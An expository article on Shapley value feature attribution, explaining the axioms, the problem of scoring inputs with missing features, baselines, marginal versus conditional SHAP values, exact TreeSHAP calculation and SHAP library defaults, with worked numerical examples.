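# Shapley values for feature attribution and how to score inputs with missing features

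## The Shapley value and why a classifier has no score for a partial input

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, which is the amount that feature raised or lowered the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, open with the example of a Titanic passenger described by three features: female, adult and third class. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and their classifier (a model that gives a score to each possible class, here survival and death) put hers at 67%. Being female raised the figure, third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

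Their classifier was a naive Bayes model, which treats features as independent within each class, so its calculation already splits into one term per feature. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees do not split this way, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Anyone who wants one number per feature therefore needs a rule for dividing joint effects. The usual rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley developed in game theory in 1953. It is well justified as a rule for division, but it requires a score for every subset of the features, and a classifier gives a score only when all of its inputs have values.

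### Dividing a profit among employees

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the Shapley value with the example of a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. Any group of employees is a coalition, including the empty group and the full staff, so d employees form 2^d coalitions. The characteristic function v gives the profit v(S) for each coalition S. (Many machine-learning papers call v the value function or the game.) Suppose the owner knows the profit for every coalition and wants to divide the full staff's profit fairly.

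Paying each employee the amount that would vanish if he or she alone stayed at home is a tempting rule, and it fails quickly. If two people can both do the same essential job, the absence of either one costs nothing, and neither would get any pay. The Shapley value avoids this by taking account of what an employee adds to every possible group of colleagues:

φᵢ = sum, over all coalitions S without i, of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

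The second bracket is the profit that i adds by joining S. The first is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i when the staff arrive one at a time in random order. There are d! possible orders, and in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them the members of S arrive first, then i, then everybody else. The Shapley value is therefore also the average, over all orders of arrival, of the profit that i adds on arriving. This second formula is easier to use by hand.

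Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used an example small enough to work out in full. Three men take a quiz and together earn one dollar for each question the top scorer got right. The first man got 5 right, the second 4, and the third none. Any coalition that includes the first man is worth $5. The second man, alone or with the third, is worth $4. The third man alone and the empty coalition are worth nothing. The three men can arrive in six different orders.

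| Order of arrival | First man adds | Second man adds | Third man adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The weighted formula gives the same answer. The first man adds 5 when he joins the empty coalition (weight 1/3), 1 when he joins the second man (1/6), 5 when he joins the third man (1/6) and 1 when he joins both (1/3). The weighted sum is 5/3 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/3 = 3.

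Lundberg and Lee told this story to 52 people recruited online and asked them to divide the money. The most common answer matched the Shapley value much more closely than it matched the rival attribution methods they tried. This is decent evidence that people find the division natural. But the story specified v completely, including what the team would earn without the second man. With a classifier, we don't know what the score would be without a given feature.

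### The axioms, and what they leave open

The argument for the Shapley value is that the formula above is the only rule for dividing a total that satisfies four axioms. Covert and Lee (2022) state them in the form most machine-learning papers use in *Shapley values*, a lecture for a University of Washington course. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody). Symmetry requires equal credit for two players who would add the same amount to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires zero credit for a player who adds nothing to any coalition, like the third man in the quiz. Linearity requires credits to add when games are combined, so if the men play two rounds and pool the winnings, each man's total credit is the sum of his credits for the two rounds.

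Štrumbelj and Kononenko break v into interactions, where a group's interaction is the part of its worth that its smaller subgroups do not already account for. In the quiz, the first man alone has an interaction of 5 and the second man alone has 4. Together they earn 5, so their joint interaction is 5 − 9 = −4, which is negative because they are partly redundant. All other interactions are zero. In a game with only one interaction, a coalition receives that amount only if it contains the whole group. Players outside the group are dummies and get nothing. Members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the amount equally. Every game is a sum of such games, so linearity fixes each player's total. In the quiz, the first man gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the second gets 4 − 2 = 2.

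Other sets of axioms also single out the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, rely on a 1985 result by Peyton Young that replaces linearity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity, which requires that a player who adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another get at least as much credit in the first. Linearity compares a game with other games, which may not matter to someone who has only one game to settle. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms still determine the Shapley value when they are imposed only on games built from the given game and its subgames.

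All of these results take v as given and determine only how to get from v to the credits. Even the dummy axiom is a condition on v, so whether a feature that the model ignores counts as a dummy depends on how one defines v. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by defining a model's Shapley values only relative to a chosen "simplification function", which turns each pattern of present and absent features into an input the model can accept. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) states that a given model has no unique set of Shapley values.

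### One score out of 2^d

To apply the rule to a prediction, we treat the features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. An owner can send an employee home and measure the day's profit without them, but a classifier f is defined only on a complete vector x = (x₁, …, x_d), so it has no output when features are missing. Chen and colleagues make this point in a heading, "Machine learning models are not coalitional games". With 20 features, the formula contains 1,048,576 values of v, one for each subset of features, and f gives only the value for the full set, v(all features) = f(x).

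*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) separates this gap from a better-known difficulty, the number of coalitions. Exponential computation time is a problem wherever people use the Shapley value, while the problem of defining v for absent features is specific to explaining models. Covert and Lee put the limit for exact calculation at around 20 features. Beyond that, people estimate the values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw random orders of arrival, record what each feature adds, and average the results. They calculate that about 65,000 draws per feature will keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value in the worst case, however many features there are. Even so, on the laptop they used, a single explanation for one of their models took more than an hour on a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features.

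Sampling shortens the sum, but every sampled coalition S still needs a score v(S), and the classifier has none for a partial input. Even with unlimited computing power, one would have to decide how to define v(S). *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls this the critical question, which seems right.

Each obvious way to score a partial input gives the answer to a particular question, which may not be the one the user meant to ask.

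One option is to leave the missing feature blank. Most models can't score such an input, since a weighted sum with a term missing has no value. Some models do accept blanks, usually because their training data had gaps, and *Generalized Integrated Gradients* regards this as the one case in which a model has a "natural" v of its own. But even these models learn from the data what a blank means. Suppose doctors at a hospital skip a certain blood test for patients who look healthy. A model trained on that hospital's records may well associate a blank with good health, and its score would then be wrong for a patient whose test result is merely unknown.

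Setting missing features to zero always produces an output, but zero is a value like any other, so the explanation can depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If men are coded as 0, a certain man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If men are coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, his gender gets −10.

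Zero can also have a definite meaning other than "unknown". Lundberg and Lee tested people on a second story, in which a sickness score is 5 if a patient has exactly one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, if a missing symptom is set to zero, meaning that the patient does not have it, then v is 0 for the empty coalition, 5 for either symptom alone and 2 for both. Each symptom gets a credit of ½ × 5 + ½ × (2 − 5) = 1. If a missing symptom instead means that nobody has checked for it, and half of all patients have each symptom, independently of the other, then the average score is 3 with nothing known and 3.5 with one symptom known to be present. Each symptom's credit is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × (2 − 3.5) = −0.5. The two readings give fever credits of opposite sign, although both are correct Shapley values for the same patient and model.

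Deleting the column doesn't solve the problem either, because it requires fitting a new model to the remaining columns, and the resulting score describes that new model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) concludes that the ways of representing absence "are not interchangeable" and adds that tabular data rarely contain a neutral reference point. Users will therefore probably not find a default that is free of assumptions.

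### How "SHAP value" came to have two meanings

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", that is, an estimate of what taking part in a game is worth to someone before it starts. The description of such a game includes the worth of each coalition, so Shapley did not need to consider how to score a partial input.

Statisticians who took up the idea could also score every coalition, though each score required a separate fit, because a regression can be run on any subset of the predictors. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) divided a regression's explanatory power among its predictors to find how important each one is when the predictors are strongly correlated. In that situation, ordinary coefficients mislead and useful predictors can appear to do harm. Other statisticians had arrived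 at the same division earlier, some of them without recognising it as Shapley's.

The problem of scoring a partial input arose when researchers began explaining single predictions of a finished model. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, still retrained the classifier for each subset of features. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko stopped retraining because it requires the original training data and ties the explanation to the learning algorithm. They kept the classifier fixed and averaged its output over all possible values of the missing features, weighting every combination equally.

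Their illustration is the expression (1 OR 1), which is true. Earlier methods hid one value at a time. The expression stays true when either 1 is hidden alone, so those methods gave both values a contribution of zero. This is the same mistake as in the example of two employees who can do the same job. Averaging gives v = 3/4 when both values are missing, because three of the four combinations make the expression true, and v = 1 once either value is known. Each value then gets 1/8, and together they account for the rise from 3/4 to 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, presented the approach as applicable to any classification or regression model.

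Counting all combinations equally is a choice too, though its authors described it as making no assumption about which values matter. Lundberg and Lee made a different choice in their 2017 paper, which introduced SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), the method through which most people now meet the Shapley value. They defined the score of a coalition as a conditional expectation:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

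Here X is a random case from the data, x is the case under explanation, and X_S and x_S are their values on the features in S. So v(S) is the model's average output over all cases that match x on the features in S. They use this average because, as they note in passing, most models cannot score inputs with arbitrary patterns of missing values.

This average is hard to compute. With more than a few known features, hardly any case in the data will match all of them. So a few lines further on Lundberg and Lee replaced it:

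E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

On the right, the known features keep their values from x, and the remaining features (X_rest) are drawn from the whole data distribution, regardless of the known values. This is the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee labelled the step "assume feature independence", and under that assumption the two sides are equal. Covert and Lee teach it as "drop conditioning". An optional further step for linear models replaces each missing feature with its average value and evaluates the model once.

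For example, suppose a loan model uses income and postcode, and only an applicant's postcode is known. The conditional expectation averages the model's output over the incomes of people who live in that postcode. The marginal expectation averages over the incomes of everyone in the data, so it uses the same mix of incomes for a poor district as for a rich one. The two expectations would be equal if income were independent of postcode.

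In most real data, features depend on one another, and the marginal expectation can then be far from the conditional expectation it approximates. After 2017, the name "SHAP value" therefore covered two quantities, one defined by the conditional expectation and one computed with the shortcut from the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) repeated the definition for models made of decision trees in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, and named two obstacles to using it, estimating the conditional expectation and computing the exponential sum.

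The conditional and marginal expectations both satisfy the Shapley axioms, so the axioms can't decide between them. The uniqueness theorem in the SHAP paper holds for a given way of turning coalitions into model inputs, so each expectation yields a unique set of Shapley values for its own v. Researchers therefore began to defend the marginal expectation as the right definition, although Lundberg and Lee had offered it as a convenience. Chen and colleagues trace the split to this point in the 2017 paper and list the names now used for each version. "Observational" and "conditional" Shapley values use the conditional expectation, while "interventional" and "marginal" ones use the marginal expectation. A chart labeled only "SHAP values" could show either version.

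### A model with two features

A model with two features, each of which is 0 or 1, is enough to show the disagreement. In the data, each feature is 1 half the time, and the two are equal 90% of the time. So 45% of cases are (1,1), 45% are (0,0), 5% are (1,0), and 5% are (0,1). The model is f(x) = x₁, which copies the first feature and ignores the second. The input to explain is (1,1), for which the output is 1.

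With two features there are two orders of arrival, and the Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({1}) ]

Four scores appear here. The model itself supplies v({1,2}) = f(1,1) = 1. For v({1}) the first feature is known to be 1 and the second is missing, and since f gives 1 whatever the second feature is, every way of filling the gap and running f leads to v({1}) = 1. One could resist this only by taking the score from something other than f. Grant it, and the formulas shrink to

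φ₁ = 1 − ½ [ v(∅) + v({2}) ]

φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ]

The Shapley values now depend on two numbers. One is v(∅), the score when no feature is known. If v(∅) is the model's average output over the data, which is 0.5, the total to divide between the features is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Using a fixed reference input instead of the average could change this total. With (0,0) as the reference, v(∅) is 0 and the total is 1.

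The other number is v({2}), the score when the second feature is known to be 1 and the first is missing. With v(∅) at 0.5, a v({2}) of 0.5 gives the second feature no credit, and each 0.1 above that moves 0.05 of credit from the first feature to the second. Running the model does not determine v({2}), because f depends only on the first feature, which is missing.

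## Filling in missing features independently of the known ones

The most direct way to get a score such as v({2}) is to fill in a value for the missing feature and run the model. Several widely used methods choose this value independently of the known features, even when the features are closely related in the data.

People who fill in missing features independently of the known ones ignore correlations in the data because they want an attribution to describe the function the model computes, and the correlations are not part of that function. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the Shapley axioms make sense as properties of the model f, and that they lose their natural meaning when they hold only for a v that mixes f with the distribution of the data. On this view, a feature that f never uses should get zero. Chen and colleagues describe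 the resulting numbers as an account of the model's functional form, which is useful to someone who is debugging a model and needs to know which of two correlated columns it uses.

### A single baseline

The simplest filler is a baseline, a fixed reference input b that supplies the values of all missing features:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

The known features, S, keep their values from the input x, and the rest take theirs from a baseline input b. Each score requires one run of the model and no estimation. The score is f(b) when no features are known and f(x) when all are known, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). Sundararajan and Najmi call these attributions Baseline Shapley values.

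One example is the function (x₁ + x₂)³, with the input (5,1) and the baseline (0,0). The four scores are 0 for the empty coalition, 5³ = 125 for the first feature alone, 1³ = 1 for the second alone, and 6³ = 216 for both. The first feature gets ½ × 125 + ½ × (216 − 1) = 170, and the second gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (216 − 125) = 46. The interaction between the two features contributes 90 of the 216, and each feature gets half of that.

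Integrated gradients, another attribution method that uses a baseline, gives 180 and 36 for the same problem. It moves all the features together in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. The two attributions are in the ratio 5 to 1, like the inputs. Both methods satisfy efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom when these are stated for f itself. The four axioms therefore no longer determine a single method for continuous features, and Sundararajan and Najmi add two more. Affine scale invariance requires that attributions stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change in the model, the input and the baseline together. Demand monotonicity requires that if f never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

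Subject to some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the enlarged list. The proof turns attribution into the problem of dividing the cost of a shared service among users with different demands, which economists had already solved. It uses scale invariance to shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative. It then adds a steep enough linear function to make f non-decreasing, and linearity allows that function's attributions to be subtracted at the end. This leaves two cost-sharing problems, for which an existing theorem gives a unique answer.

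Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, with proportionality in place of demand monotonicity. So the theorem doesn't settle which of the two methods to use unless one already has a view about those two conditions. The theorem also takes the baseline b as given, and the choice of b matters a great deal in practice.

### Zeros and averages in tables

For tabular data, the usual baselines are a row of zeros and a row of averages. Zeros are the easiest to type, and they are the source of the encoding problem that made a man's gender worth either 0 or −10. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, give the numbers behind it. The model is

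f = 2 × height − weight + 10 × gender

with height in inches, weight in pounds, and gender coded as 0 for men and 1 for women. The man is 70 inches tall and weighs 135 pounds, so his prediction is 140 − 135 + 0 = 5. In a linear model, a feature's Baseline Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the input and the baseline. If men are 1 and women 0 instead, the formula 2 × height − weight − 10 × gender + 10 gives every person the same prediction as before.

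| Baseline | Height | Weight | Gender | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros, men coded 0 | 140 | −135 | 0 | 5 |
| Zeros, men coded 1 | 140 | −135 | −10 | −5 |
| Averages, either coding | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The row of zeros describes a man with no height or weight under the first coding, and a woman with no height or weight under the second. This man's gender contributes nothing when he is compared with a man, but lowers his prediction by 10 when he is compared with a woman. Each answer is right for its own comparison, but a user who types zeros probably doesn't realize they are choosing between the two. The example doesn't violate affine scale invariance, because that property applies only when the baseline changes along with the data, and here the baseline stayed at zero when the coding changed.

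The average baseline gives the same attributions under both codings. It gives 0 for height and weight, because this man is average in both, and −5 for gender. However, the average person is half male and half female. This does no harm in a linear model, where the prediction for the average person equals the average prediction over all people, but it can in a decision tree. Suppose the tree sends everyone with a gender code below 0.5 to the left and everyone else to the right. The average person, at exactly 0.5, goes right with whichever gender is coded as 1, so the attributions again depend on the coding. For features with several unordered categories, such as blood type, an average of the codes is meaningless.

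### Pixels, frames and words

Images raise another difficulty. Suppose the baseline is a black image and the picture shows a black cat on a white sofa. Replacing one of the cat's pixels with a black pixel changes nothing, so for every coalition S

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S)

and the pixel's Shapley value is zero, whatever the model does with it. All the credit goes to the sofa and to whatever else isn't black. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) calls this problem zero-baseline insensitivity.

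Changing the baseline colour only changes which pixels get too little credit. Chen and colleagues point out that using the average image as the baseline gives too little importance to regions that resemble the average. Another common choice is to replace a patch with a blurred copy of itself, which removes detail but keeps the overall colour and brightness. A patch of clear sky hardly changes when blurred, so it gets little credit even if the model relies on it to recognise an outdoor scene. One proposed remedy is the maximum distance baseline, which is as far as possible from the input. This gives every pixel a chance of credit, but each image then has its own baseline, which makes it hard to compare the attributions of two images. There may be no single image that represents the absence of information.

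The same property is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant whom a bank has denied a loan and who wants to know what to do about it. Hearing that age counted against them would not help. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation divides the whole difference among things the applicant could change, such as whether they finished high school. But somebody has to choose the baseline carefully, and the reader has to keep it in mind when interpreting the numbers.

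For text, researchers have to choose what replaces a missing word. Some language models, such as BERT, were trained to predict words hidden behind a special placeholder. That placeholder is a natural filler for these models because it stood for an unknown word throughout training. Models that generate text one word at a time usually had no such placeholder in training, so researchers blank the word out or substitute something neutral. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also list a paraphrase of the sentence as a possible reference.

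Current work on vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, uses simple replacements like these. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) tested six such models on 230 multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each video frame and each word as one feature. They removed a frame by setting all its pixels (or, for some models, its precomputed features) to zero, and a word by replacing it with whitespace. The score was the logit of an answer letter, which is the number the model assigns to that letter before converting its scores into probabilities. They estimated the Shapley values by random sampling.

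In five of the six models, the video contributed less than an equal share when credit was divided among the video, the question and the answer options. In all six, a typical frame contributed less than a typical word. Pollard and Wray conclude that the models under-use video. That may well be true, but the comparison depends on how thoroughly the two replacements remove information. A black frame is still a picture, and a model may react to it in ways unrelated to the missing content. Consecutive frames also show nearly the same thing, so when one is blacked out, its neighbours still supply most of what it showed. Because these frames share the credit, single frames would be expected to score low even in a model that depended heavily on the video.

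### Averaging over a background dataset

If no single baseline is convincing, one can use many. Let the background dataset be a collection of n complete rows, usually taken from the training data. The score of a coalition is then an average over the rows b:

v(S) = (1/n) × sum over b of f(x_S, b_rest)

Each term is the v of one baseline game. Shapley values are linear, so explaining the prediction against each row separately and averaging the attributions gives the Shapley values of the averaged game. Sundararajan and Najmi call this Random Baseline Shapley. If the rows are a random sample of the data, v(S) is an unbiased estimate of the marginal expectation E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which Lundberg and Lee introduced as a shortcut.

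The attributions now add up to f(x) minus the average prediction over the background rows. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers this average as the reference over the output for a single auxiliary input, because the auxiliary input can be arbitrary. For a model that predicts salaries, the attributions account for the gap between a person's predicted salary and the average prediction, which is easy to explain to that person.

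In the two-feature example, the input is (1,1) and f returns the value of the first feature. The four possible baselines and their shares of the data are enough for the whole calculation.

| Baseline | Share of the data | v(∅) | v({2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 45% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
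| Weighted average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With (0,0) as the only baseline, the attributions are (1, 0). With the marginal expectation, they are (0.5, 0). The total is smaller because half of the background rows already have a 1 in the first position, so the attributions against those rows are zero. The second feature gets zero against every row, so it gets zero on average. Any other dataset in which the first feature is 1 half the time would give the same attributions, regardless of how the features are correlated.

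#### Where the replacement values come from

Copying all the missing values from one row keeps the dependence among the missing features. Two older schemes ignore this dependence. The product of marginals takes each missing feature's value from a different randomly chosen row. Uniform sampling, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko used, draws every possible value with equal probability, however rare it is in the data. If annual incomes run from zero to ten million, uniform draws average five million, and nearly everyone's income looks unusually low by comparison.

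Sundararajan and Najmi show with a small example that the product of marginals can change the total of the attributions. Take f = x₁ × x₂ and the input (1,1), with data in which half the rows are (0,0) and half are (1,1). If missing values are taken together from the same row, the average prediction is 0.5 when neither feature is known. It is still 0.5 when one feature is known to be 1, because the other is 1 in half the rows. Each feature therefore gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. If each missing value is drawn from a separate row, both features are 1 only a quarter of the time, so the average prediction starts at 0.25 and each feature gets ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.375. The total rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with the same model and data. Both schemes ignore the link between known and missing features, but the product of marginals also ignores the links among the missing ones, for no obvious gain. Chen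 and colleagues suggest that this stronger assumption may be why it is less common.

#### Which rows to compare with

The choice of background rows is a choice of comparison group. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature has a closed form:

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average in the background data. For the man in the encoding example, a background of men gives his gender 0, an evenly mixed background gives −5, and a background of women gives −10. These figures no longer depend on how anyone coded gender, only on the people he is being compared with. In medicine, one may want to know why an older man has a higher predicted risk of death than other older men. A background of older men answers that question. With the whole population as the background, much of his risk score would go to his age and sex, which his doctor already knows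 about.

A symmetric model can give its features unequal credit when the input is compared with a population. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁ + x₂, where each feature is 1 or 2, independently of the other, and the input is (2,2). If the first feature is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%, the first gets 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the second gets 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) disagree in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They argue that the attributions are meant to account for the difference between this prediction and the average one, and a value close to its own average contributes little to that difference. Their reply seems right for anyone who has chosen the average as the reference. Someone who wants equal credit can choose a baseline in which the two features have equal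 values.

### Exact values for decision trees

A background of 1,000 rows multiplies the work by 1,000, and each row still requires 2^d coalitions. For decision trees and collections of trees, interventional TreeSHAP avoids the second problem by computing the exact Shapley values for one tree and one background row without listing any coalitions.

A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input and sends it along a path to a leaf, which holds the output. For a coalition S, the input to the tree is a hybrid that takes the features in S from x and the others from the background row b. Consider one leaf with value w, and look at each feature that appears on the path to it. There are four possibilities:

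- Both x and b pass all the tests on that feature. The feature makes no difference to whether a hybrid reaches the leaf.
- Neither passes them all. No hybrid can reach the leaf, and it drops out of the calculation.
- Only x passes. The hybrid must take this feature from x, so the feature has to be in S.
- Only b passes. The hybrid must take this feature from b, so the feature has to be outside S.

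Suppose that a features must come from x and c features must come from b. The leaf then contributes w to v(S) if S contains all of the a features and none of the c features, and otherwise it contributes nothing. The Shapley values of this small game follow from the random order of arrival. A feature that must come from x adds w if it arrives after the other a − 1 features of its kind and before all c features of the opposite kind, since its arrival completes the path. A feature that must come from b subtracts w if it arrives after all a features and before the other c − 1, since its arrival diverts the hybrid from the leaf. Counting the orders gives

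credit for a feature that must come from x: w × (a − 1)! c! / (a + c)!

credit for a feature that must come from b: −w × a! (c − 1)! / (a + c)!

All other features get zero from this leaf. Every hybrid ends at exactly one leaf, so the tree's v is the sum of these leaf games. By linearity, a feature's Shapley value is then the sum of its credits over the leaves. No step is approximate.

Suppose a small tree scores loan applications. An applicant with a low income scores 0. An applicant with a high income scores 10 if their debts are low and 4 if their debts are high. The applicant whose score we want to explain has a high income and low debts, and the background row has a low income and high debts.

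| Leaf | Value | Must come from the applicant | Must come from the background row | Income gets | Debts get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 | none | income | 0 | 0 |
| High income, low debts | 10 | income, debts | none | 5 | 5 |
| High income, high debts | 4 | income | debts | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | | | | 7 | 3 |

Calculating the Shapley values directly gives the same result. The score is 0 with nothing known, 4 with only income known, 0 with only debts known, and 10 with both known. Income gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 10 = 7, and debts get ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3.

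If a model sums the outputs of several trees, the program adds up the attributions for each tree. With a background dataset, it averages the attributions over the rows. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the trees and the number of rows, whereas the direct method requires twice as much computation with each additional feature.

The trick works because a leaf is a product of yes-or-no conditions, one per feature. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other models that are sums of such products, including the Cox models common in survival analysis. It replaces the sum over coalitions with an integral over a single variable t. For a given t, every other feature is present with probability t, independently of the rest, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The result is a polynomial in t, and for d features, evaluating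 it at about d/2 well-chosen points gives the integral exactly. On a problem with 396,065 features, one explanation took about five minutes on a graphics processor.

In all of these calculations, "exact" means exact for the background rows that the user supplied. If those rows are a sample from a larger population, the attributions still carry sampling error, which Mohammadi and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover. The guarantee also does not cover rounding error.

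#### What the software does by default

Most people leave these choices to a program, most often SHAP, the Python library that grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. As of June 2026, its documentation lists the tree explainer's default setting as "auto", an option added in version 0.47. With this setting, SHAP uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, it uses a path-dependent method, which follows the tree with the known features and, at each test of a missing feature, weights the branches by the number of training cases that went down each one. Chen and colleagues class this method as an approximate form of the conditional expectation. Two people who run the same function on the same model can therefore get different kinds of Shapley value if only one of them supplies background data.

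SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. Its separate component for tabular data, which fills in missing features from a background dataset, keeps at most 100 rows by default. A user who supplies 10,000 rows gets explanations based on a random sample of 100 unless they raise the limit. In May 2024, project contributor CloseChoice proposed a warning for this situation in *improve transparency concerning background samples*.

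SHAP also has a default output scale. For a two-class model built with XGBoost, a program for training collections of trees, it explains the logarithm of the odds unless the user asks for probabilities, which the tree explainer offers only with the interventional method. By default, an attribution of 0.5 is therefore 0.5 in log-odds, not in probability. Defaults also vary between libraries. The newer package shapiq uses the path-dependent method in its main tree explainer, although it also offers an interventional one.

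### Setting an input as an intervention

SHAP's documentation cites Janzing and colleagues for its interventional option, and their paper contains the best-known argument that the marginal expectation is the right definition of v and not just a substitute that is easier to compute. The argument rests on the difference between observing a value and setting it. Seeing a low reading on a barometer makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, the second case is written with a do-operator, as do(reading = low). Setting a variable this way removes the influence of whatever normally determines it.

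Janzing and colleagues apply this to the model itself. They distinguish a real feature of a person or object from the number entered into the model. Normally the two are equal, but they don't have to be. In the loan model that used income and postcode, an applicant's real income and postcode are related, but a programmer can change the postcode field without affecting the income field.

The inputs cause the output, simply because the program computes the output from them. No other causal knowledge is necessary. In particular, it doesn't matter whether income affects where people live or the other way round. If one sets the inputs in S to the values x_S, the remaining inputs keep the joint distribution they had before, so the expected output is

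E[ output | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. Nobody has intervened on the missing features, so they keep their dependence on one another, which is a reason to copy them together from one row instead of using the product of marginals. Under the conditional expectation, by contrast, postcode can get credit for income's effect on the model's output.

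If this is right, the SHAP paper's definition was wrong, and its approximation corrected the mistake by accident. Janzing and colleagues say that researchers who had worked on estimating the conditional expectation more accurately were therefore improving the wrong thing. They also note that SHAP's developers had by then changed the tree explainer accordingly, and that Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) had already presented the main ideas in a more abstract form.

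The formula follows from how a program works, so it is hard to dispute. But one can question the premise that an explanation should concern only the program and not the population on which people use it. The intervention also gives the model inputs whose values may never occur together, and the argument does not guarantee that the model's outputs on those inputs are worth averaging.

Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models, where they take βᵢ × (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) as the true attribution. They simulated correlated data with 3 and with 10 features, 1,000 times each, and set some of the coefficients to zero. They also fitted small linear models to randomly chosen features from a dataset of smartphone motion recordings. In each setting, the marginal version came closer to the true attribution than the conditional version. But for a linear model, the formula they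 take as the truth is the closed form of the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version could differ from it only through estimation error, and a defender of the conditional expectation would not accept it as the truth. The experiments do establish that the gap between the two versions is large enough to matter on real data, but the case for the marginal expectation has to rest on the causal argument.

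The name "interventional Shapley values", which comes from this argument, is misleading because it suggests a prediction of what would happen if someone intervened in the world. A person who gains a degree will probably also earn more, but the interventional calculation changes the education field and leaves the income field alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of getting the degree. Some researchers do use "interventional" for effects in the world. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), an "interventional baseline" fills in the missing features according to the causal structure of the data, so a change in education would also change income. Chen and colleagues prefer the name "marginal Shapley values" to avoid this ambiguity.

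## Averaging over what the known features make likely

The case for the marginal expectation treats missing features as inputs that nobody has set. One can instead treat them as unknown and use the known features as evidence about them. Then v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. This is the conditional expectation, E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ], which Lundberg and Lee used in their original definition of SHAP values.

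In the two-feature example, the second feature is 1 in 50% of cases, and in 45% both features are 1. So someone who knows only that the second feature is 1 should expect an output of v({2}) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9. The average output with nothing known is still 0.5, and the attributions are

φ₁ = 1 − ½ (0.5 + 0.9) = 0.3

φ₂ = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2

The total is still 0.5, as it was with the marginal expectation, but 0.2 of it has moved to the second feature. Critics object to giving credit to a feature that f ignores, while defenders answer that knowing this feature improves one's estimate of the output.

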